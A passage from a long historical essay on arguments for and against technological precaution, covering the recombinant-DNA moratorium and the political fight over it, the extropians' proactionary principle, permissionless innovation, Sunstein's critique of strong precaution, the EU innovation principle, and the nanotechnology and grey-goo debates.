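### Hysteria and doomsday

In early 1977 the dispute reached Congress. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed prison and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, to license and regulate laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. The New York legislature also passed a restrictive bill.

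Scientists lobbied hard against all this. Berg travelled to city councils and testified to Congress that political control over the content and methods of research would "discourage and disillusion young scientists". In New York, Zinder, who had asked whether his colleagues had any guts, led what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) calls "furious lobbying". Governor Hugh Carey vetoed the bill in the summer of 1977 as a restriction of academic freedom. Zinder could consistently believe both that scientists should pause and that legislators shouldn't make them.

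The language changed along with the politics. Berg wrote to a Californian legislator that the matter had become "charged with hysteria". Watson called the moratorium he had signed "a silly emotional response" and compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. This is the familiar argument from past false alarms, made with one example. The comparison is weak, because the absence of a nuclear war hardly shows that the danger was imaginary.

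By 1981 people in the new industry were also attacking their critics' motives. When the Genetics Institute, a company founded by Harvard scientists, wanted to open a laboratory in the neighbouring city of Somerville, it blamed the earlier concerns on "left wing radicals" with Marxist aims and on politicians seeking headlines. One of its founders, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. A local alderman asked the scientists how they thought people in Somerville should feel about something that had frightened scientists like them five years before. The question was fair, because Watson, Berg, Cohen and Boyer had been among the frightened, and calling the public hysterical did not explain why the scientists' own fear had been reasonable.

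The scientists did have reason to complain. Time headlined its article "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life", and one magazine cover showed a purple mushroom cloud rising from a test tube. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters chanted "we will not be cloned", although the scientists were cloning genes and had no means of cloning people. Such images conveyed the size of the risk no better than Watson's adjectives did. But the press was not uniformly hostile. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that Medical World News promised its readers "No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials" in 1973. Two months before the 1974 letter, The New York Times described bacteria that might make insulin for diabetics.

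### The evidence on risk

While this went on, some scientists were collecting evidence, and five pieces of it helped to change official opinion.

In 1974 Curtiss sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum supporting the moratorium and asking for tighter restrictions in some respects. He spent much of the next two years breeding a weakened strain of E. coli K-12 for use at the EK2 level. His group made it vulnerable to bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in the gut, then tested whether it could survive or pass on its plasmids. They found that even ordinary K-12 was hard to keep alive outside the laboratory. In April 1977 Curtiss wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, that putting foreign DNA into these strains posed no danger to people. His opinion was influential because he had earlier called for caution and could explain what had changed his mind.

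Two months later about 50 specialists, many of them experts on gut infections, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They reviewed existing studies, including British experiments in which volunteers had swallowed K-12 and excreted it within days. Sherwood Gorbach, the chairman, reported general agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause an epidemic. A germ needs many traits working together to colonise people, make them ill and spread, and K-12 lacks most of them. This was good evidence about epidemics but, as some participants said afterwards, weaker evidence about whether K-12 might pass its plasmids to hardier gut bacteria or harm a single technician who swallowed a large dose.

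Cohen and his colleague Shing Chang instead tried to show that the supposedly new combinations were not new. They found that living *E. coli* containing the *Eco*RI enzyme could cut and rejoin DNA inside the cell, and could even join fragments of mouse DNA to a plasmid. Cohen concluded that recombinant DNA made in a test tube was just a selected case of something that happens in nature. The experiment did not fully support this conclusion, because he and Chang had treated the cells chemically to make them take up the mouse DNA. It showed that such a union could happen, but not that it often does. Even if it does, a natural origin does not guarantee safety, since plagues are natural too.

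Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test, which resembled the experiment Pollack had feared. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. Their team put the complete viral DNA into K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for antibodies, which would reveal even a slight infection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice. The researchers produced infections by injecting viral DNA cut free from the plasmid, or by using bacterial viruses that carried two copies joined end to end, but this DNA and these viruses were enormously less infectious than polyoma itself. The NIH found the results reassuring, but two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in Nature that the positive results deserved more attention. Both readings fit the data, which showed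 that infection was very unlikely by one route and possible but inefficient by another.

The guidelines had delayed this test because the team needed a P4 laboratory. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson says that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". This is a real drawback of precaution, and a better argument against the early rules than any claim that they were silly. The NIH could have reduced the delay by giving risk experiments priority from the start.

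In 1977, biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches, called introns, that have to be cut out before a cell can use the gene. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a natural animal gene in *E. coli* would usually fail to produce its protein, harmful or not.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. According to Distillations, the rules ceased to be mandatory in 1981. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, gives a different account in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He writes that some of the organisers of Asilomar proposed a voluntary code, but Fredrickson and the committee's chairman chose to relax the rules further and keep the committee. Walters was there, and his account is more specific. He estimates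 that research was delayed by two or three years at most in total, while Watson recalled a delay of four years for work on cancer viruses.

### Professional interest or learning?

Historians disagree about why the restrictions fell away. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who had sat on the Cambridge review board, argued that scientists kept control by defining the problem as a technical one that only they could solve. Susan Wright developed the argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994), showing that discussion had narrowed from the many hazards raised in 1974 to whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the easiest question to answer reassuringly. She also linked the retreat from regulation to the field's growing commercial promise.

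According to Yi's research, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter calling for a moratorium. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Cohen stayed out of Genentech and told Stanford's patent attorney that he would make no personal gain. However, he campaigned against legislation and produced one of the main pieces of evidence against it.

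Berg and Fredrickson saw the same years as a period of learning. In a February 1978 draft revision of his 1974 letter, Berg wrote that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published the draft, because by then he didn't need to. Walters likewise defends the early caution as prudent given what anyone knew in 1975. Fredrickson adds that people should judge Asilomar without considering that no disasters followed. This is fair to both sides, since whether the absence of disasters proves the warnings wrong is a separate question.

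Each account explains something that the other doesn't. If scientists had cared only about their careers and patents, they probably would not have stopped their own experiments in 1974, when the patent was already in prospect. Self-interest also does not easily explain why Curtiss changed his mind, because he had built his reputation on the need for safer strains. And the NIH relaxed the rules most for K-12, where the evidence was best. But nobody ran a comparable programme of tests on the hazards that were no longer on the agenda, and the evidence about K-12 cannot explain why Congress left private companies outside the law.

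Wright and Krimsky seem right about who chose the questions, and Berg and Fredrickson about the answers to the ones that were asked. An incident in San Francisco also supports the critics who doubted that scientists would police themselves. In early 1977 researchers there cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the clones for weeks after they discovered the mistake, though no one was hurt. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

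### Did the talk of hysteria change anything?

The original warnings pass all three tests of influence. The people who wrote the rules used the warnings, and the NIH committee and its guidelines followed the 1974 letter closely in time and content. Financial and competitive pressures worked against restrictions. The residents of Cambridge also had an effect, but only locally. By 2024 some ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Biotechnology companies had come to like them, because a firm about to spend millions on a building wanted to know in advance what the city would allow. When Biogen applied to expand in Cambridge in 1982, no citizens came to object. Before a hearing that year, Vellucci told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes.

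The case that the charge of hysteria shaped the rules is much weaker. The timing fits, since Watson and Berg were using such language in 1977 and the federal bills failed soon afterwards. But Carey justified his veto on grounds of academic freedom, and when Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, he cited new scientific information, including Cohen's experiment. Politicians had also noticed that Japan might take the industry if America dropped it. Kennedy's legislation died in a House committee partly because its chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee handling the bill strongly disliked each other.

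## How did the case against caution become a written principle?

The scientists who complained of hysteria in 1977 were fighting particular bills and proposed no general rule for new technologies. Two groups of writers later did. The extropians, a circle of futurists centred in California, produced the proactionary principle in 2004, and political scientists, journalists and think-tank analysts made the case for permissionless innovation. European companies also lobbied for an "innovation principle", which officials then wrote into EU documents. Very little of this is binding. The best arguments concern the losses that restrictions cause and don't depend on calling anyone timid, but several of the writers also called their opponents fearful.

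### FM-2030 and the extropians

The extropians took some of their optimism from Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-born novelist who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. His motto, according to Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever*, was "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up". Like Fedorov, he accused people of resignation more than of fear. In *Up-Wingers* (1973) he complained that right and left were both resigned to "humanity's basic predicament". Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* quotes this passage as the start of a new political axis.

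He also did not want to leave innovators alone. In *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, the reviewer loved the optimism of his first book but was dismayed that the second called for collective child-rearing, a United Nations council to plan transport and communications, and a ban on sporting contests. Optimism about technology is evidently compatible with wanting a government to direct it. Later admirers kept his optimism but dropped the planning, and the axis became a contrast between two kinds of character. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, for example, applies his terms to Marc Andreessen and contrasts him with "risk-averse Down Wingers" who "yearn for limits."

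The philosopher Max More, who had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving, moved from Britain to California and launched *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the group's discussions, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that its mailing list may have mattered more than its conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

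Max More wrote the group's creed and kept revising it. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) contrasted the "practical optimism" of extropians, who take charge of creating a better future, with the faith of people who wait for God, the state or even extraterrestrials to provide one. He called it absurd to accept natural limits on lifespan meekly and declared "no limits unquestionable". He wrote that extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", then added, "We regard timidity and stagnation as unworthy of us". He gave no test for telling when care becomes timidity, so readers could cite him in support of either caution or boldness.

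In the harsher 1995 version, More opposed an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe", a line he had removed by 1998. He also renamed the principle of "Boundless Expansion" as "Perpetual Progress". More (2000) explained in a message to the list, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, that the old name had sounded to many people like growth for growth's sake, with a "pave over the universe" image.

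There is some dispute about how libertarian the extropians were. When Bostrom wrote that extropianism included something like anarcho-capitalism, More objected that the Principles had never made libertarian ideas part of the definition, and Bostrom (1997) apologised in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*. But Bostrom had been partly right. In his 1995 text, More made "spontaneous order" one of five principles, said that the free market embodied it, and looked forward to a system of distributed power that would succeed democracy, among other things. He later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

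His argument for liberty works best for people who experiment on themselves. Extropians wanted to judge the risks of a drug or an implant for themselves and take responsibility for the result, much as Bogdanov did with his blood exchanges. But a person who releases a new organism imposes a risk on neighbours who never agreed to it, and the Principles offer those neighbours little. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) wrote that the group wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. That description leaves out the Principles' sentence about careful development, but it fairly conveys their tone.

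### More's reply to Bill Joy

In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Why the future doesn't need us* that humanity give up certain lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. People on the extropian list discussed him under the subject line "Luddites are everywhere!" Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More's reply to Joy, was more careful. More said he appreciated Joy's courage in laying out his fears in public, but he also accused him of "unbalanced fear-mongering" and hoped Joy would never become a successful Neville Chamberlain of technology.

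More's first objection was that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these are relatively easy to detect. He argued that a partial halt would therefore disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to malicious ones, so open societies should speed up and work on defences at the same time. In terms of the calculation at the start of the report, More was claiming that the share of risk removed by delay is about zero, or negative. The argument is serious, but it doesn't follow that stopping achieves nothing just because not everyone will stop. A halt by the few laboratories that lead a field could gain time even if it didn't last.

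His second objection was about the harm caused by delay. Ageing and death, he wrote, are a "serial extinction of humanity" that people have learned to rationalise, and anyone who holds back research into them is complicit. Those deaths belong in any estimate of that harm. But the phrase obscures the fact that when people die one at a time, others survive to go on looking for a cure, whereas an actual extinction leaves nobody to do so.

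Near the end, More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who scorns "the most cautious people" for asking how man may be preserved. More was now ranking survival below the pursuit of knowledge rather than disputing the risk, so an estimate of the risk could not settle the disagreement. He was entitled to rank them that way for himself, but the choice he was discussing would be made for everyone.

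### The proactionary principle, clause by clause

Four years later, after the Extropy Institute held an online "Vital Progress Summit," More turned his position into a rule. He published *The Proactionary Principle*, which had seven clauses, as a draft for public comment.

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms its carriers. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main malaria mosquitoes in Africa, within 11 generations. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. But nobody can be certain how losing the mosquito would affect other species, and a drive would be hard to recall once it had spread. A government might have to decide whether to allow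 a release.

| Clause | More's rule | Applied to the mosquito |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom to innovate is valuable, so those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof | Opponents must make the case for a ban |
| 2 | Judge risk by available science and not popular perception, and allow for biases in reasoning | The cage experiments count, while public unease does not |
| 3 | Deal with known threats before hypothetical ones | Malaria comes before possible ecological damage |
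| 4 | Treat natural and technological risks alike, and count all the benefits | A death from malaria weighs as much as a death caused by the release |
| 5 | Estimate what is lost by abandoning the technology, including the risks of the alternatives | Add up the deaths during a delay and the drawbacks of relying on insecticides |
| 6 | Restrict only where harm is both significantly probable and severe, allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction proportionate | A remote chance of ecological collapse may not justify any restriction, while a likelier harm might justify monitoring or a trial on an island |
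| 7 | In choosing among restrictions, put people before other species, health before environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before transient | Almost every ranking favours release, except that the drive is hard to reverse |

More's principle therefore favours release, perhaps with monitoring. The weak precautionary principle of the Rio declaration may well allow it too, since nothing in it prohibits the release, even if the ecological damage could be irreversible. The two rules differ when the evidence of danger is thin. A regulator following Rio can insist on a cheap island trial first, while More's first and sixth clauses require the regulator to show that the harm is significantly probable before insisting on anything.

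Strong precaution would instead delay or prevent the release. More quotes the Wingspread statement, drawn up by scientists and activists at a meeting in Wisconsin in the late 1990s, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The researchers would have to satisfy the government about the ecology before they released anything, and children would go on dying of malaria while they tried. More also gives an "alternative formulation", though he names no one who proposed it, that would permit no new technology without scientific proof that no harm will result. The release could never happen under that wording.

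Some of his criticisms are good. A restriction can itself damage health, and regulators who ignore natural hazards will misjudge artificial ones. He also complained that precaution, even in its name, casts innovators as "reckless" and their critics as "responsible". This accurately describes the recklessness framing, but it would have been more persuasive if he had not called the other side "Luddites" in the same paragraph.

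The principle's main flaw is in clauses 6 and 7. In the invented example from the first section, a year's delay was worthwhile because it halved a 1% chance of a very large loss. The delay also fits More's call for decisions with a "high expectation value". But clause 6 allows a restriction only if 1% counts as a "significant" probability, and More never said how large a probability must be to count. Clause 7 then gives extra priority to more certain threats, although expected value already accounts for certainty, so uncertainty counts against a threat twice. Extinction is hypothetical until it happens, and only its irreversibility would raise its place in the ranking.

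More (2005) improved the principle the next year in *The Proactionary Principle*, expanding it to ten clauses but leaving the burden of proof where it was. The new version asked decision makers to hear everyone affected, use disinterested experts, respect differences in people's values and set a date for reviewing the decision. In the mosquito case, they would hear from villagers near the release site.

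More's principle was not binding on anyone. He wanted regulators, where there had to be any, to adopt it, and he suggested industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards as substitutes for restriction. He feared that global regulation would impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. Supporters were less measured. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* equated precaution with relinquishment and said that it leads to "millions of avoidable deaths". The Extropy Institute closed in 2006.

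### Warnings from inside the circle

Two of the best-known early writers on AI danger came from the extropian circle, so the extropians did not simply favor speed. One was Bostrom, whom More thanked, among others, for comments on the 1998 Principles. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed machine intelligence among the technologies that might end humanity's future, and argued that ordinary risk management fails for such hazards because nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Some transhumanists thought this a betrayal. The sociologist Steve Fuller, co-author of *The Proactionary Imperative*, wrote on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Bostrom's outlook was "precautionary rather than proactionary" because he treated risk as a threat instead of an opportunity.

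Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, once saw technology as a contest between growth and fear. In his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled growing up sure that history had two sides, with the scientists and engineers who raised living standards on one and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines on the other. Anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits seemed to him to be fishing for applause or secretly plotting to regulate it. He first began to doubt this view in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. Some of his fellow enthusiasts trusted unassailable diamond walls to protect them. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the debate he had noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

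Yudkowsky kept his plan to build AI as fast as possible, but his reason was now to get there before nanotechnology did. In February 2001 he was still defending half of Joy's case on the list. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the threats "more or less real" but the remedies unworkable, and accused Joy of "future panic". He concluded only later that his own haste had been a mistake, which suggests that a person can accept a warning for a long time without changing their plans.

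Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, went through the old archive and was surprised at how much of today's argument over AI was already there. The participants are still arguing. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate in January 2026 at which More repeated that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and former president of the Extropy Institute, said that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." Another futurist, Wood (2023), had objected in *The rise of AI* that More's recent writing implied only two choices, to be intimidated by AI and stop it or to appreciate its benefits and hurry. The early extropian list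 included positions other than these two.

### Trial, error and permission

The second route began in political science with *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which Aaron Wildavsky of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people discover safety by taking risks. He gave the example of jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but, if done regularly, lowers it for the rest of the day. Someone who refuses the first risk therefore forgoes the larger protection. Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that nobody try anything until it is proved harmless, and he thought this demand would stop people from learning which things are dangerous.

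Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means keeping enough wealth, knowledge and variety in reserve to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. He thought anticipation was sensible where people can foresee a hazard and know what to do about it, but that they seldom can. He also thought that a society that uses its resources to guard against imagined hazards has less left to deal with real ones.

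The philosopher Robert Goodin had raised a good objection to this before Wildavsky published. Writing about nuclear power in 1980, he argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors are small, show up quickly and can be corrected. Wildavsky preferred many small, scattered trials, which meets the objection for most products. Small trials don't help much with a gene drive, which is designed to spread, and Bostrom's argument about extinction takes up the extreme case of an error that can't be corrected. Wildavsky's case is strong for most hazards, because most are of ordinary size.

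Virginia Postrel, then the editor of Reason, turned similar ideas into a political division. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) she set "dynamists", who want an open-ended future shaped by experiment and competition, against "stasists". Her stasists were either reactionaries, who want to keep things as they are, or technocrats, who welcome change so long as somebody controls it. FM-2030, the original Up-Winger, would have counted as a technocrat. Her categories describe attitudes to control fairly well but are less useful for deciding a particular case, because a dynamist who wants a pause on one experiment and a stasist who dislikes all experiments may ask for the same law.

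By then the US government had adopted something like the dynamist position for the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, after work led by Ira Magaziner, an adviser to the president. The *Framework* called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions, keeping any necessary rules minimal, predictable and simple. The reasons were practical, chiefly that the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the policy, but it could not bind Congress. In October 1998 Congress passed a three-year moratorium on new taxes on internet access. Permission by default evidently left room for a rule against a specific harm, since the same spending bill required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under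 13.

The analyst Adam Thierer turned this history into a doctrine. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), written at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, he argued that experiments with new technology should be allowed by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He presented the 1997 framework as a model. In an earlier article, from 2013, he borrowed Wildavsky's idea of resilience and ranked responses to a new technology from prohibition, through regulation in advance, to resilience and simple adaptation. He wanted policymakers to start from the permissive end. The book has no legal force, and its exception means that a critic with evidence can still win the argument, but the critic must produce that evidence first, as in More's first clause.

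The 2013 article also popularised "technopanic", a word that scholars had used for moral panics about new media. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses Thierer's definition, which covers "intense public, political, and academic responses" to the arrival or use of a technology. This is an odd definition of panic, because an intense response can be justified. It would include the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley do say plainly that the label doesn't make a technology harmless and that many critics of AI make level-headed arguments.

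Their list of warning signs is uneven. A writer who ignores the downsides of an extreme proposal deserves the criticism. But they also count calls for sweeping regulation as a sign of the "technopanic mentality", so anyone who thinks a hazard is very large and proposes a remedy to match becomes suspect for that reason alone. Their examples of extreme rhetoric include a passage by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among AI systems will favour selfish behaviour. He may be wrong about how machines will evolve, but he gives a reasoned argument, and calling it extreme does not address any of his reasoning.

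### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The most influential academic attack on precaution came from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who did not share this enthusiasm for permission and who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strong principle is paralysing: most decisions carry risks on every side, so it rules out every course, including doing nothing. If a government must not allow anything that might cause serious harm, it can't release the gene-drive mosquito, which might damage an ecosystem. It also can't refuse to release it, since refusal might leave children to die of malaria.

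Sunstein then asked why people still feel that the principle guides them. He answered that they look at only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, and assume that nature is benign. This is a theory about fear, as his title suggests, but he applied it to people in general and had already made the logical argument without it. He did not object to weak versions of the principle, and he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

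Defenders of strong precaution have replied in two ways. The legal scholar Noah Sachs argued in 2011 that the principle assigns the burden of proof, as drug licensing does. A company has to show that its drug is safe, while a regulator who rejects the drug has nothing to prove because the regulator isn't selling anything. On this reading the principle does not lead to paralysis, because refusal is the default. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), added a consistency test, which rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid.

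Sachs shows that a strong rule can function, since drug agencies make decisions every week, but not that the default is the safer choice. In the mosquito case, the default leaves children sick. Steel's test addresses this problem by requiring governments to compare the harms on both sides, which brings his principle much closer to the calculation Sunstein wanted. Sunstein's objection still holds against the bare slogan that nothing risky may go ahead.

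### The European innovation principle

Precaution has more legal force in Europe than anywhere else. The EU's governing treaty requires that environmental policy be based on the precautionary principle, and courts apply it. In May 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of their danger to bees. Bayer and Syngenta, which made them, sued. That October the heads of a dozen companies, including Bayer, Syngenta and BASF, wrote to the presidents of the main EU institutions through the European Risk Forum, an industry-funded think tank. They asked officials to take full account of the impact on innovation whenever they considered precautionary legislation. They called this the innovation principle.

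EU institutions adopted the principle quickly. In May 2016 ministers from the member states endorsed it in Council conclusions, which express a political position and are not law. In 2018 the Commission described it as a commitment to assess effects on innovation whenever it develops policy, and it instructs staff to do so in its internal guidance. The principle also appears in a recital of the 2021 regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating obligations. In practice, officials have to consider innovation when they assess a proposal, but they don't have to give it any particular weight. No company can overturn a safety rule in court by citing the principle, whereas a government can defend one by citing precaution.

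Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, charged in 2018 that the principle was a tool of the chemical, tobacco and fossil-fuel industries for weakening rules that protect health and the environment. The companies' interest is hard to deny, since some signatories had products under review, and Bayer was still fighting the insecticide restrictions in 2021, when it lost its final appeal. But the origin of a proposal doesn't settle its merit, and it is reasonable to ask a regulator what a rule will prevent people from inventing. The better criticism is that Commission staff were already supposed to consider innovation when they assessed the impact of new laws. The companies mostly gained the word "principle", which let lobbyists present the idea as equal in standing to a treaty obligation.

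### "A coward's epistemology"

The 2013 letter was written in the bland language of corporate lobbying. Chip J (2026) takes the opposite tone in *The Coward's Epistemology*, an essay for Capitalism Magazine that opens with the delays to Golden Rice. Much of his reasoning is familiar. He distinguishes a "reasonable-sounding" precautionary principle from an "operational" one that puts the burden of proof on innovators, which is the distinction between the weak and strong versions. Like Sunstein and More, he complains that officials treat the status quo as safe when it is killing people. He also calls precaution "loss aversion encoded into law", an idea close to Sunstein's psychological account.

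The differences are in what he adds about character. He says regulators "chose the regulator's desk over the engineer's bench" and presented the choice as virtue. He writes that calling precaution prudent is "like calling a phobia good risk management". He accuses a generation of technically capable people of abandoning the impulse to build, then immediately says his point about incentives is not cynicism about individuals. He also uses the argument from rivalry, calling precaution a handicap that only the West bears. The charge of cowardice gives the essay its title, but it is not a premise of the argument.

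Chip J argues that, in place of precaution, companies that injure people should face ruinous lawsuits, insurers should price the danger, investors should do their own checking, and the criminal law should deal with fraud. These pressures work tolerably well when a victim can identify the cause of an injury and the company can pay. They work less well for nuclear power, the technology he most wants to free. Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst ones.

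His history has a similar problem. He describes the years from about 1870 to 1960 as an experiment in building without having to prove that nothing would go wrong, and includes antibiotics among its triumphs. In 1937 an American company sold an early antibacterial drug dissolved in a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Penicillin reached American pharmacies after that, and from 1945 the government tested every batch.

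## How did fear of public fear shape nanotechnology policy?

When Bill Joy and Max More argued in 2000 about whether to give up nanotechnology, the machines that worried Joy did not exist. Scientists and companies working on less ambitious nanotechnology, such as powders and coatings with grains a few millionths of a millimetre across, soon began to worry that these hypothetical machines would frighten the public and turn it against the whole field. Surveys and workshops found little sign of this, but the worry still affected policy. It increased hostility to a proposed study of the machines, and Congress dropped the study in 2003. It also helped scientists who wanted research on toxic particles, which might already have been in products on sale.

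### Drexler's self-copying machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which means building products atom by atom with nanoscale machines he called assemblers. A single assembler could make only things far too small to see, so a useful factory would need an enormous number of assemblers. Drexler's solution was for them to build more assemblers.

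In *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom quote Eric Drexler's calculation of how fast self-copying machines might multiply. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. The copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. "Grey goo" is the name for the mass of machines that would then have replaced everything else.

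The arithmetic is right, but the doubling lasts only as long as the machines have energy and raw materials. Some bacteria divide almost as fast, every 20 minutes, and they have not destroyed the Earth. Drexler remarked in the same passage that the chemicals would run out long before that point. He feared instead a tougher machine that could feed on almost anything and outcompete living things.

He warned that unless people learned to live safely with assemblers, the future would probably be "both exciting and short", but he didn't oppose the technology. He thought somebody would build assemblers regardless, so he wanted the United States and its allies to research them vigorously and build them first. Although he had raised the alarm, he was making the familiar argument that a rival will go ahead anyway.

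### How the alarm spread

Grey goo was mostly a topic for enthusiasts for more than a decade, until Joy's essay in Wired brought it to a much larger audience. He argued that a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large installations, whereas the new technologies might require little more than knowledge, so small groups could misuse them. Their products, unlike a bomb, might also copy themselves. He saw no adequate defence, so he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. By December 2003 Joy had moved closer to Drexler's position. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reported that Joy had told Wired that people needed to "give the good guys a head start".

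In *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, Laurent and Petit (2005) date the start of the wider public debate to 2003 and name three events that set it off. The first was Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, in which a company builds a swarm of flying nanorobots to serve as a camera and loses control of it. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its main reason was that nobody knew what the particles would do in the body or the environment, though it also listed grey goo among the long-term dangers. In April the Mail on Sunday reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

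Scientists and politicians responded with ridicule. Harry Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality". Ian Gibson, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, objected to his mentioning grey goo at all, saying, "When a prince speaks, people will listen". The prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never believed in grey goo. That month the ETC Group also falsely denied ever having spoken of it. Rip and van Amerom suggest that both had used the idea to draw attention to other risks and no longer needed it.

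Some scientists openly feared the public's reaction. When *Prey* came out, the German physicist Wolfgang Heckl imagined frightened voters calling their senators, and said "it could have a real impact on our funding". Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) said the nightmare was that the public would reject nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified food in Britain. The editorial also warned scientists against glib reassurance, and said they could hardly expect the public to distinguish between kinds of nanotechnology when they had used the label in their own grant proposals to win government money.

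### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the Nobel Prize with Kroto, said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

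The two men then exchanged letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler protested that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in position and let their atoms bond as they normally do. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, already build molecules precisely without fingers.

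Smalley accepted Drexler's example of enzymes and ribosomes but replied that they work in water, so they can't make anything that is chemically unstable in water. He listed silicon crystals, steel, copper and aluminium among the materials they can't produce. He argued that if Drexler's machines would work without water, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

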